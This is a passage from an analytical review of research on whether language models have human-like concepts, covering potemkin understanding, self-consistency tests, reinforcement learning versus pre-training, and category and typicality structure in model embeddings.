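These were image classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about what language models learn from text. They do show that researchers can find a concept in a network, and even remove it cleanly, without showing that the network uses it. Later experiments on language models gave better evidence of use. Changing Othello-GPT's record of the board changed which moves it made, and removing features from Pythia disrupted its grammar.

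### Whether concepts must be human-like

Mitchell and Krakauer argue that human understanding depends on concepts that work as compact mental models of causes, which people can build from little data. They ask whether a huge system of statistical correlations might do the same job, and whether its solutions should then still be called shortcuts. They suggest that AlphaFold's predictions, which no person could match, might reflect a different kind of understanding. They think statistical models suit problems that need enormous amounts of stored knowledge, while human understanding suits problems with little data and clear causes.

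Millière and Rathkopf call it mechanistic chauvinism to assume that a model lacks an ability because it doesn't work as people do. A network can add if it has learned a general method of addition, even one that people don't use, but not if it only looks up memorised sums, because then it has no answer for a sum it hasn't memorised. Millière and Rathkopf accept human abilities as a starting point for research on models, but not as a standard that every ability must meet.

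For many concepts, how people use them determines which answers are correct. A model that consistently called sonnets haikus would still not have the concept HAIKU. It seems reasonable to require that a model apply such a concept roughly where people do, but not that it rate the same examples as typical or use the same internal process. Beger and colleagues give a practical reason to want a closer match: people can more easily predict what a model will do in a new situation, and follow its explanations, if its concepts resemble theirs.

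The standard also has to be one that people meet. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, warns against comparing models with an inflated picture of human ability that excuses people's mistakes as slips while treating models' mistakes as signs of what they lack. When Lovering and Pavlick showed 150 people three examples of each kind of image, the majority's choice of name for a new image was right only 63% of the time. Some of the edges were hard to tell apart, and we wouldn't conclude from these errors that the people had no concept of a fuzzy edge.

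Rule and Piantadosi argue that having a concept is a matter of degree, and propose a measure of it from information theory. Children take years to master colour words, and many can recite numbers and count before they understand quantities. A reader who has just learned what "fierljeppen" means has only a rudimentary concept of it. If models also have concepts by degrees, it is more useful to ask which of the six criteria a model meets for a given concept, and over what range of cases, than whether it passes overall. Allowing for degrees doesn't show that Blockhead has concepts, because a longer list would give it more correct answers without giving it any more of a concept.

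### What a system knows and what it shows

Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what someone does on a particular occasion. Infants under about nine months don't search for hidden objects, and Jean Piaget took this to mean that they don't know the objects still exist. Many later psychologists think these infants do know, but forget to search or can't coordinate the movements.

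Language models face similar obstacles. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which Hu and Frank (2024) asked models whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" was the better sentence, and also compared the probabilities the models gave to each. The probabilities often revealed a better grasp of grammar than the answers did. This matters most for base models, which may be unable to answer in the required format and still give the right completion a higher probability. Van Duijn and colleagues make the same point about false-belief tests, which check whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief.

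A model may also need more computation than a test allows. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built one that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. Given a sentence about someone who had to buy larger jars because something was too big, it first favoured "jars" as the missing word, but after more repetitions it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". Memorised answers can interfere with a general method. Nanda and colleagues found that a small network had already developed such a method for a kind of addition while its memorised answers were still causing errors on new sums.

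Beger and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they showed their puzzles to the models as pictures. o3 produced the correct grid for only 29% of the puzzles, but stated the intended rule for 40%. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, which has little to do with the concepts in the puzzles. Accuracy overstated the models' ability when the puzzles were given as numbers and understated it when they were given as pictures.

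If every failure could be blamed on some obstacle, no test could count against a model. Millière and Rathkopf therefore excuse a failure only if the obstacle lowers performance and is independent of the ability being tested. Counting syllables, for example, is part of recognising a haiku, so being unable to count them doesn't excuse a model's failure to recognise one. It also helps to remove the obstacle and see whether the model then succeeds, as Hu and Frank did.

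### Whether the ability came from pre-training

All the models that Beger and colleagues tested had been through post-training, as have most models in studies of concepts. It is especially hard to tell what reinforcement learning contributed to their abilities. When developers use it to improve reasoning, a model attempts problems with checkable answers, and training makes its successful attempts more likely. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes two accounts of the effect. One is that this training only brings out what the base model can already do, because a model that never finds a correct solution gets no reward to learn from. The other, which the paper supports, is that the model learns to combine simpler skills into new lines of reasoning.

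Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models by the share of problems they solve at least once in k attempts, known as pass@k. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, then for that problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Yue and colleagues found that base models could already produce correct answers within 128 or 1,024 attempts, and that with enough attempts they often caught up with versions trained with reinforcement learning. Even a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts. Some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so the team checked some of the mathematical reasoning by hand and also used programming problems, which are harder to solve by guessing.

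Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, investigated why reinforcement learning had raised the accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 competition mathematics problems. They let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of positions. Accuracy rose to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the full gain. Making the base model begin with the word "Alright" alone recovered 35% of the gain.

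The base model could evidently carry out most of the steps. However, a few words can redirect a whole solution, and using the base model's own top choice at the same positions removed most of the benefit beyond the opening word. In this case, reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model more about which steps to take than about how to carry them out.

Experiments on models trained from scratch help reconcile the two accounts, because the researchers know exactly what was in the pre-training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pre-trained small models on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems of that length, reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128. When they applied it to problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the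 base model could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose on both these and longer problems, so the models had learned to combine operations in ways that the base model couldn't.

They also varied how often the simplest problems in the pre-training data used a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. With no such examples, or only 0.1%, reinforcement learning failed to carry the skill over to the new setting. With 1%, it succeeded even on problems of 20 operations. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that some small models could perform every individual step reliably but didn't improve with reinforcement learning, because they never happened to produce a complete solution. After a little training on examples of combined steps, reinforcement learning became effective.

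So when a reasoning model uses a concept correctly, pre-training probably supplied much of what it needed, but the model may have learned to combine the concept with others after pre-training. This inference is uncertain because these experiments concern mathematics more than concepts like BIRD, and because developers also post-train models on worked examples, which can add knowledge directly.

### Which criteria each view accepts

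No text-only test would be enough for researchers who think text can't supply concepts, since the octopus could in principle pass it without being able to pick out a coconut. They would want something like Lovering and Pavlick's test of grounding. An internal representation might also persuade some of them, if the model's success depended on how well that representation matched things in the world and not just patterns in text.

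Those who blame the training objective can accept all six criteria. Stability under rewording matters most to them, because they expect training on exact tokens to tie a model to particular words. But to show that the objective is at fault, they need to compare models that differ only in how they were trained, because one model's score can't establish the cause.

People who think prediction can produce concepts also accept the six criteria, and give the most weight to internal representations that a base model uses. Piantadosi and Hill would add that a model's symbols must combine and support inferences in the right way. If a model can define a concept but not use it, and researchers have ruled out unrelated obstacles, all three groups have reason to doubt that the model has the concept, whatever they consider sufficient for having one.

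## Whether models can use the concepts they define

AI developers test language models on many of the exams that people take. Mancoridis and colleagues worked out when such an exam would measure a model's understanding, and then counted how often models misused concepts they had defined correctly.

### Why exams work for people

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a rule that sorts strings of text into valid and invalid uses. Let X be all the strings relevant to the concept HAIKU, including possible definitions and possible poems. An interpretation of the concept is a function

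f: X → {0, 1}

that gives valid strings a 1 and invalid strings a 0. One interpretation, f*, is correct. The set Fₕ contains every interpretation that a person might have, so each member of Fₕ other than f* is a way for people to misunderstand the concept.

A keystone is a set of questions that only people with the correct interpretation get entirely right. Formally, it is a minimal set S such that, for any f in Fₕ,

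if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

As a simplified example, suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways. Some think the lines have five, eight and five syllables, and others think any three lines make a haiku.

| Interpretation | Accepts a 5-7-5 poem | Accepts a 5-8-5 poem | Accepts a 4-4-4 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Yes | No | No |
| A person who expects 5-8-5 | No | Yes | No |
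| A person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A model | Yes | No | Yes |

A teacher could test people with the 5-8-5 poem alone, because everyone in this example who misunderstands haikus would wrongly accept it. That one question is a keystone. The model in the last row passes this test by rejecting the 5-8-5 poem, but it wrongly accepts the 4-4-4 poem. No person in this example judges the two poems that way, so the teacher would have no reason to check for it.

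Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. A model has potemkin understanding if it gets every question in a keystone right but doesn't have the correct interpretation. Each string it then gets wrong is a potemkin.

An exam made for people is also valid for language models when Fₗ, the set of interpretations that models might have, equals Fₕ, meaning that models misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. The exam would still be valid if models had misunderstandings of their own, as long as each of these also led to a wrong answer.

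Even when neither condition holds, a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample of the same kind. But people usually want to know whether the model can use the concept in other tasks, and the score is evidence of that only if the model has no potemkins.

### How often models misused concepts

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Mancoridis and colleagues then gave it a four-line poem whose first line ended in "out" and asked for the missing last word of the third line. It wrote "soft", but when asked separately whether "out" and "soft" rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't. GPT-4o also explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. But when asked for a length that would complete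 a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, it failed to give one between 5 and 9.

To find out how common such failures are, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it). The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers also gave it tasks that required using the concept.

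| Task | Example | Published failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying | Say whether two words are a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generating | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Editing | Fill a gap in a poem to make it a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

The published rate for classifying is twice the share of wrong answers. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions gets half of them right, and Mancoridis's team wanted guessing to score 1:

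rate = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A model with 72.5% accuracy is wrong 27.5% of the time, so its rate is 2 × 0.275 = 0.55. The team didn't double the other two rates, since guessing rarely produces a valid analogy or haiku. On the published scale, classifying looks like the hardest task, although the models made the fewest mistakes on it. (The version in the conference proceedings gives 0.44 as the overall rate for classifying, but the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

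Results for the three groups of concepts suggest that some of these failures had other causes. When the models judged whether the writers of Reddit posts showed a particular psychological bias, they agreed with the majority of three psychologists only about 65% of the time. But when they wrote their own examples of the same biases, other psychologists judged only about 16% of them wrong. A model that didn't understand the biases would probably do badly at both tasks. The low agreement on Reddit posts is more likely due to the posts themselves, since it is often unclear whether a stranger's complaint about a boyfriend shows, say, naive cynicism.

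Game theory had the opposite pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash correctly classified 82% of the examples but failed every task that required it to write one. Some of these tasks were difficult for reasons other than the concept. One was to construct a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), sometimes without repeating any number. A person who understands Pareto optimality could easily get this wrong without a chance to check their work. Game theory also accounts for 630 of the 791 judged edits, so the overall rate for editing is weak evidence about the other concepts.

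The rhyme and triangle failures are harder to explain in this way, because neither task required much besides the concept.

### Whether models agree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept might apply one wrong rule consistently, or no single rule. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to write five examples and five non-examples of each of the 32 concepts. They then showed each one to the same model in a new conversation and asked whether it was an example of the concept. A model might, for instance, offer "time" and "mine" as a slant rhyme and later deny that they are one.

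Earlier research had found a similar gap. According to Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, researchers reported in 2024 that GPT-4 and other models often couldn't correctly answer questions about AI-generated text and images. Nouha Dziri, one of the researchers, said that for people, by contrast, "understanding is a prerequisite" for producing the right text.

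Mancoridis and colleagues also used a more general method, which started from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When a model got a question right, they asked it to write five more questions about the same concept, answer them, and then make a version of each answer with a subtle error. Finally, the same model graded all the answers, and the team counted every grade that differed from the expected one. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that two people are third cousins if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. This is correct, but Claude marked it wrong when grading it.

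The table gives the share of mistakes or disagreements in each test, without the doubling. Guessing would give 50% in every column.

| Model | Examples it misclassified | Own examples it disagreed with | Own answers it graded unexpectedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 32% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 30.5% | 18% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27% | 4.5% | 43% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 6.5% | 41% |
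| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5% | 6.5% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 2% | 25% |
| o3-mini | not tested | 1.5% | 33% |

On average, the nine models in these two tests disagreed with their own examples 11% of the time and gave unexpected grades 31% of the time. On the doubled scale, these are an incoherence score of 0.22 and a potemkin rate of 0.62.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted their own examples almost a third of the time, so for many concepts they can't have been applying one rule throughout. But DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which developers trained to reason at length before answering, hardly ever contradicted theirs, so not all language models share this incoherence. A model could also be coherent and still use concepts incorrectly. Qwen2-VL was usually consistent with its own examples but misclassified more of the researchers' examples than any other model, as one would expect from a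 consistent misunderstanding.

Mancoridis and colleagues describe the potemkin rate from self-grading as a lower bound. They reason that a model that rejects its own answer has made a mistake in either answering or grading, and that either one shows misunderstanding. A model that wrongly approves a wrong answer has also misunderstood something, but the method doesn't count this. The bound applies to the share of grades that went wrong, which is 31% rather than 62%. Since one mistake in either step is enough to produce a disagreement, the models could have been wrong less than 31% of the time in each step.

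Some of these mistakes may also not involve the concept. The researchers told the model to approve an answer only if it was "completely correct", including the reasoning, so it might reject a correct answer because of a small flaw in the explanation. A model that approved everything would get half of the grades wrong, because it would miss every error it had been asked to insert. Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 43%, was close to this. Some models may have been bad at inserting or noticing subtle errors, which would explain why o3-mini was so consistent about its own examples but gave unexpected grades to a third of its answers.

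### Objections to the potemkin results

Mancoridis and colleagues consider GPT-4o's answers about rhyme "irreconcilable with any answer that a human would give". This is plausible for a case as simple as "out" and "soft", but less so for every concept in the benchmark, because students often memorise definitions for an exam without being able to apply them. If people do this with a concept, then defining it is not a keystone even for people, and a model that defines the concept but misuses it has made a mistake that people also make. The researchers assumed that definitions are keystones and did not test this by listing the ways people misunderstand each concept.

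Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a definition may not be enough. In their example, we may not trust that a student who can state the quadratic formula understands it until we see the student apply it a few times. They therefore simulated stricter exams, in which a model had to define a concept and also classify up to four examples correctly, and checked whether models that passed would get ten further questions right. Models did so for 19% of concepts when the exam required only a definition, and for 40% when it also required four correct classifications. Even the stricter exam would have passed models on many concepts that they later misused.

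However, ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model with 72.5% accuracy whose errors fell at random would meet it only about 4% of the time. The models met it for 19% of concepts, which suggests that they used some concepts reliably and made most of their errors on others.

Another objection is that the doubled scale makes the failures look more common than they were. A reader could easily take a potemkin rate of 0.55 to mean that models got more than half of the questions wrong. The researchers doubled the scale so that guessing scores 1 on every yes-or-no test. This is a sensible way to compare a model with guessing, but it hides how often the model was right.

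The most serious gap is that nobody measured how well people do on the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that the tasks are not too hard for people, and an appendix gives examples of mistakes that someone who understands the concept wouldn't make. But they chose these examples to illustrate the point, so they don't show how often people who define a concept correctly then misuse it. If people got 5% of the classifying questions wrong, the models' 27.5% would be much worse, but if people got 20% wrong, much of the models' failure would reflect hard questions.

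It is also unclear how much the results show about pre-training, because all the models had been post-trained. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 allow a rough comparison, since DeepSeek made both from the same base model. R1, which had much more training in reasoning, disagreed with its own examples less often (2% versus 6.5%) but got more of the edits wrong (52% versus 36%). How a model uses a concept therefore depends partly on post-training.

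### More consistent models repeated more mistakes

The seven models in the benchmark came out in 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 491 concepts. They measured generator-evaluator consistency, which is how often a model's judgement of its own output agrees with the instructions it followed to produce it. This matters because developers increasingly have models check their own work, for example by reviewing code they have just written.

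The 12 tests are of three types:

- **Changing a question.** The model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to answer it. It might change "What is 3 + 5?" to "What is 3 + 15?" while keeping the options 8, 9, 10 and 11.
- **Judging an explanation.** The model gives an answer with a correct, wrong or incomplete explanation, as instructed, then judges the explanation. An incomplete one might be that 11 is prime because 2 and 3 don't divide it.
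- **Checking examples and properties.** The model lists examples of a concept, or properties that an example has, then checks whether they hold.

Mancoridis and Hitzig adjusted the results for guessing. If a model agrees with itself in a share C of cases, and guessing would produce agreement in a share p, then

adjusted consistency = (C − p) / (1 − p)

On a yes-or-no test, 90% agreement gives a score of (0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.8. The models averaged 0.89 on recognising their own examples of a concept, but only 0.60 on checking their own lists of examples. They did no better than guessing at recognising that their own explanations were incomplete. The models also differed widely. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o gave consistent answers nearly every time on several of the tests about examples and properties, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much worse on similar tests. These differences weren't mainly random,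 because when the researchers repeated 200 of the tests five times each, about 92% of the results matched the most common result for that test.

If consistency is a sign of understanding, one would expect more consistent models to make fewer mistakes. To test this, Mancoridis and Hitzig used a collection of realistic medical cases in which models had made mistakes that doctors confirmed. They measured how often each of the ten models repeated the mistakes associated with each medical concept, such as triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). They then fitted this equation:

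log-odds of repeating a mistake = β₀ + β₁A + β₂C

A is the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions about the concept, and C is its adjusted consistency on that concept. More accurate models repeated fewer of the mistakes, but β₂ was 1.116, so models that were more consistent repeated more of them. If two models are equally accurate but one is 0.2 more consistent, the more consistent model's odds of repeating a mistake are about 25% higher, which would raise a 30% risk to about 35%.

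Mancoridis and Hitzig call this the consistency dilemma, because developers want models that apply a concept in the same way when they write and when they check, but these models may also make more mistakes. One possible reason is that a model that consistently misapplies a concept will pass its own errors when it checks them. In a case like the medical examples, a model might treat advice on chest pain as complete without a warning about when to call an ambulance. It would leave the warning out when writing the advice and fail to flag the omission when checking it.

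The evidence for the dilemma is fairly thin. The comparison covers only ten models, and after allowing for this, the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.036). It also depends heavily on one of the 12 tests, in which models had to write an incomplete explanation and then recognise it as incomplete. When Mancoridis and Hitzig excluded this test, the link became much weaker. They point out that the test resembles a common mistake in the medical cases, where a model gives broadly correct advice but omits a safety warning.

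That test may also penalise thoroughness. If a model is asked for an incomplete explanation but gives a complete one, and then correctly judges it to be complete, the model would count as inconsistent. Yet a model with this habit might also leave out fewer warnings. The researchers checked the form of the models' outputs and found few problems, but an explanation can have the right form and still be more complete than they asked for.

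Comparisons between concepts within the same model matter most for judging whether a model has a concept. Once Mancoridis and Hitzig controlled for differences between models, β₂ fell to 0.147 and was no longer distinguishable from zero (p = 0.66). They found no clear sign that a model was more or less likely to repeat mistakes about the concepts it applied most consistently. So if a model is consistent about triage and inconsistent about heart attacks, we can't infer that it handles triage better.

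Frequent disagreement is still evidence against understanding, at least when the model has followed its instructions. But to show that a model has a concept, a researcher can't rely on agreement and needs an independent standard of correct use, such as the doctors' judgements in these cases.

### How reliable the newest models are

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, putting a list in order and recognising that an event in a question never happened. The exam measures whether a model that can do a task once can do it again when the details change. It doesn't measure potemkins directly, because the models didn't have to define anything first.

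The exam has 544 questions in 136 families of four. Each family consists of an original question and three variants that require the same skill but use different names, objects or layouts. Kelly and colleagues put every question to each model six times. For each family, they then calculated the probability that all 16 answers would be right if four of the six attempts at each question were picked at random. This measure is strict. A model that gets just one of its 24 answers in a family wrong scores one third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four attempts at that question leave out the wrong answer.

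The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. On the strict measure they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Much of this drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers instead of one. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and if its errors had fallen at random, it would have got all 16 right for only about 70% of families. It scored much higher because its errors were concentrated on a few questions.

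The pattern within families is more informative. A model that lacked the concept or skill behind a family should fail most of its questions. But when one of the best 12 models failed anything in a family, it usually failed only one of the four questions and got the others right every time. This was true of 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, depending on the model. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. All the models together failed it in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three questions only 11 times in total. Something about that variant must have made it hard for models, even though Kelly and colleagues had checked that it followed the same logic as the others.

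They conclude that when the best models fail, it is rarely because they lack the ability. The questions support this but don't show that the models have a concept that works in every case. A model might have the right concept and fail to apply it to an unusual picture, or it might have several narrower methods that together cover most variants.

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. Longer reasoning helped much less with vision than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less, its strict score fell by 42.4 percentage points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 on vision tasks. A model that miscounts overlapping keys has probably not misunderstood what a key is or how to count, so most of these errors are weak evidence about its concepts, and even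 weaker evidence about what it learned from text.

A smaller group of errors looks more like memorised association. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model gave the standard solution to a well-known puzzle although the question differed in a crucial detail, or it accepted a false premise. But these cases make up less than 1% of all answers, and people make similar mistakes. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that never happened, three named a real treaty.

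Unlike the potemkin benchmark, this exam has a measured human score. Working alone with pen and paper, people got 90.8% of the original questions right, below the best models' score on the whole exam. Four people tried each original question, and all four got it right for only 86 of the 136. Kelly and colleagues didn't have people repeat the questions or try the variants, so nobody knows how people would do on the strict measure. The questions are also not a fair sample of easy tasks, because the team kept only those that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

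These scores do support one part of the argument about potemkins, that models and people go wrong in different places. In a larger set of 315 candidate questions, people did best on vision, with 84% right, and worst on mathematical and rule-following tasks, with 76%. On the final set, models got 98% right on mathematical and rule-following tasks and 83% on vision. Among narrower types of question, those that people found hardest tended to be easiest for models. People did worst on logical deduction, for example, which models almost always got right. This comparison concerns which tasks are hard rather than how anyone misunderstands a particular concept, so it doesn't establish that Fₗ and Fₕ differ. But it is a reason not to assume that questions that expose a confused person will also expose a confused model.

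## Whether models organise concepts as people do

Models and people find different tasks hard, and they may also organise their concepts differently. People know that a sandal is a kind of shoe, that a robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin, and that having wings is part of being an airplane in a way that carrying passengers is not. A model could lack some of this structure and still have concepts. But people use this structure to draw inferences, so researchers have tested how much of it models share.

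### Kinds within kinds

In 2023, Shani and colleagues ran early tests of whether models organise concepts as people do, before sketching their method of concept-aware pre-training. They took 100 everyday things, such as an egg, a dog and an elevator, and looked up broader and narrower categories for each in WordNet, a database that sorts nouns into categories and subcategories. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sandal is a type of shoe. BERT and T5, two older models that aren't built to answer questions, had to complete "sandal is a type of" instead, and the researchers accepted the answer if "shoe" was among the model's 50 most likely words.

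The models recognised 30% to 83% of the broader categories and 43% to 60% of the narrower ones. Six members of the research group answered a sample of the yes-or-no questions, and they recognised 88% of the broader categories and 96% of the narrower ones.

The researchers then tested three principles that govern how people's categories fit together, using only relations that a model had already accepted.

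| Principle | Example | GPT-4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | If sandals are shoes, then shoes are not sandals | Better than BERT and T5, with some violations |
| Transitivity | If sandals are shoes and shoes are footwear, then sandals are footwear | Held in 83% of cases |
| Inheritance | If footwear is manufactured, then shoes and sandals are manufactured | Held in 73% of cases |

When GPT-4 had already extended a property down one level, for example from footwear to shoes, it extended the property to the next level, such as sandals, 85% of the time. BERT did better than GPT-4 on inheritance, at 85% for everyday categories such as shoes and 80% for narrower ones such as sandals.

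These failures are partly due to the materials. WordNet lists an anklet as a kind of shoe, and the properties came from an automatically built collection that led to questions like "Does footwear affect the skeletal system?" Inheritance also has real exceptions, since penguins are birds but don't fly. This noise can't explain most of the failures on narrower categories, because people answered 96% of those questions correctly. But the researchers didn't measure how often people respect transitivity or inheritance on the same questions, so we can't tell how far GPT-4's 83% and 73% fall short of human performance. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

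### Category boundaries in embeddings

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that looked at embeddings instead of answers. The researchers digitised data from three classic 1970s experiments, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with ratings of how typical each item is. The researchers compared these data with embeddings from more than 40 models. These were mainly base models, so the study is more informative about pre-training than most.

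The researchers first tested whether the models' embeddings fall into the categories people use. They put each word into the sentence "This is a ___", took the model's internal state for the word at every layer, and used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the words into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the match between the groups and the categories on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance. The models' scores at their best layers averaged about 0.55. Choosing the best layer by its match with the human categories raises the score somewhat, but every model did better than chance.

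They also report an average of about 0.45 for the input embeddings, before any context comes in. This is hard to reconcile with a table in their appendix, where no model scores above 0.29 on any of the three datasets and Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, stays below 0.04. The evidence that categories are present is therefore stronger for the later layers than for the input.

Size mattered surprisingly little. BERT-large, with only 340 million weights, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Models of BERT's type, called encoders, also did better in a smaller comparison of models trained on similar data. Shani, Soffer and colleagues suggest that understanding language and generating it may require different architectures.

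Next-token prediction's reward for exact wording can't explain why the larger models do worse than BERT, because BERT's training also rewards one exact token, the hidden word. A more likely explanation is that a next-token model's state at the word "robin" has to help predict whatever follows, which may be a verb or a comma, whereas BERT's state there can draw on the whole sentence.

### The cost of a category

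*From Tokens to Thoughts* also compares how efficiently people and models group things. A category saves effort because one can treat its members alike, but it loses the differences between them. The researchers express this trade-off as a cost, where a lower cost means a more efficient grouping:

cost = complexity + β × distortion

The weight β sets how much distortion matters, and they used β = 1. Complexity is the amount of information, in bits, that an item's group gives about which item it is. For N items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on,

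complexity = log₂ N − (1/N)(n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …)

Suppose there are eight items in two groups of four. Picking out one of eight items takes 3 bits. Once the group is known, four possibilities remain, which takes 2 more bits to settle, so the grouping costs

3 − (1/8)(4 × 2 + 4 × 2) = 3 − 2 = 1 bit

Four groups of two would cost 2 bits, eight groups of one would cost 3, and a single group of eight would cost nothing.

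Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group. In a simplified example, the eight embeddings are points on a line, at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 11, 12, 13, 14. With the two obvious groups, the distortion is 1.25 and the total cost is 2.25. Splitting the points into four pairs of neighbours lowers the distortion to 0.25 but raises the complexity from 1 bit to 2 bits, so the total is again 2.25.

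The groups that k-means found in the models' embeddings scored as more efficient than the human categories, whatever the number of groups. The researchers conclude that models compress meaning aggressively, while people keep less efficient categories because they are more useful for flexible reasoning.

However, the method makes this result hard to avoid. K-means searches for the groups with the least distortion in a model's embeddings. People's categories have no embeddings of their own, so their distortion is also calculated from a model's. Suppose that people, for good reasons, swap the items at 4 and 11, just as they class bats with mammals although bats fly like birds. The complexity is still 1 bit, but the distortion rises from 1.25 to about 15.7. Almost any categories that people drew up on other grounds would have more distortion than the k-means groups. The lower combined complexity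 and distortion of the models' groups is therefore weak evidence that models and people follow different strategies. This combined measure also didn't predict a model's ability. Across 13 models, its correlation with scores on the MMLU exam was −0.20, which could easily be chance.

### Typicality in embeddings

A model whose embeddings separate birds from furniture might still represent all birds as equally good examples. To test for this, Shani, Soffer and colleagues measured how close the embedding of each item, such as "robin", was to the embedding of its category's name, such as "bird". They then compared the order of the items by closeness with their order by people's ratings of how good an example each one was. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orders were the same, and 0 that they were unrelated.

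Most next-token models had typicality correlations below about 0.15 when the researchers used input embeddings. BERT-large reached 0.25 to 0.38, depending on the dataset. Word2Vec, a 2013 method that gives each word a single embedding based on the words that appear near it, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that best separated categories were usually worse at typicality. At BERT-large's best layer for categories, its typicality correlation was between −0.12 and 0.15.

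The highest single result, about 0.53, came from the text half of CLIP, a system trained to match captions with pictures. This is weak support for the view that text alone can't supply concepts, because the result was on the smallest dataset, with 48 items, and Word2Vec, which was trained only on text, did better than CLIP on the two larger ones.

### Changes during pre-training

The same study followed OLMo-7B, an open base model, through 57 saved copies, from step 1,000 to step 557,000 of its pre-training. At first its internal groups hardly matched human categories. By step 100,000, a little under a fifth of the way through, the score for this match had risen to about 0.45, roughly 80% of its final value. The score then rose slowly, while the layer that best matched human categories moved from the 29th to the 23rd. Other measures of the model's internal organisation also changed quickly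 at first and slowly later.

The researchers interpret the later shift as a change from memorising to a more efficient code. Their measurements show where in the model the categories were clearest, but not whether the earlier copies had relied on memorisation. They do show that next-token prediction gave this model roughly human category boundaries without any post-training, mostly fairly early in training. Ge and colleagues found a similar early change in Pythia, although they tracked single features rather than whole categories.

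The study leaves out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because it needs access to embeddings. It also can't show what a model would answer if asked how typical a penguin is of birds. People can judge typicality by many features, including size, song and flight, and a model may have all this information without placing "robin" especially close to "bird".

### Typicality in probabilities and answers

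An alternative is to use the probabilities that a model gives to sentences. *Do language models learn typicality judgments from text?* (Misra, Ettinger and Rayz, 2021) tested whether models gave a higher probability to "a robin is a bird" than to similar sentences about less typical birds. It also tested whether models, like people, more readily extend new information to a whole category from its typical members, for example from "robins can dax" to "all birds can dax". Agreement with people was modest, with correlations of up to about 0.40 for large versions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The researchers thought this reflected how hard it is to learn human-like categories from language alone. *Using Artificial Populations to Study Psychological Phenomena in Neural Models* (2023) later found a significant link between probability and typicality in nearly all of Rosch's 1975 categories.

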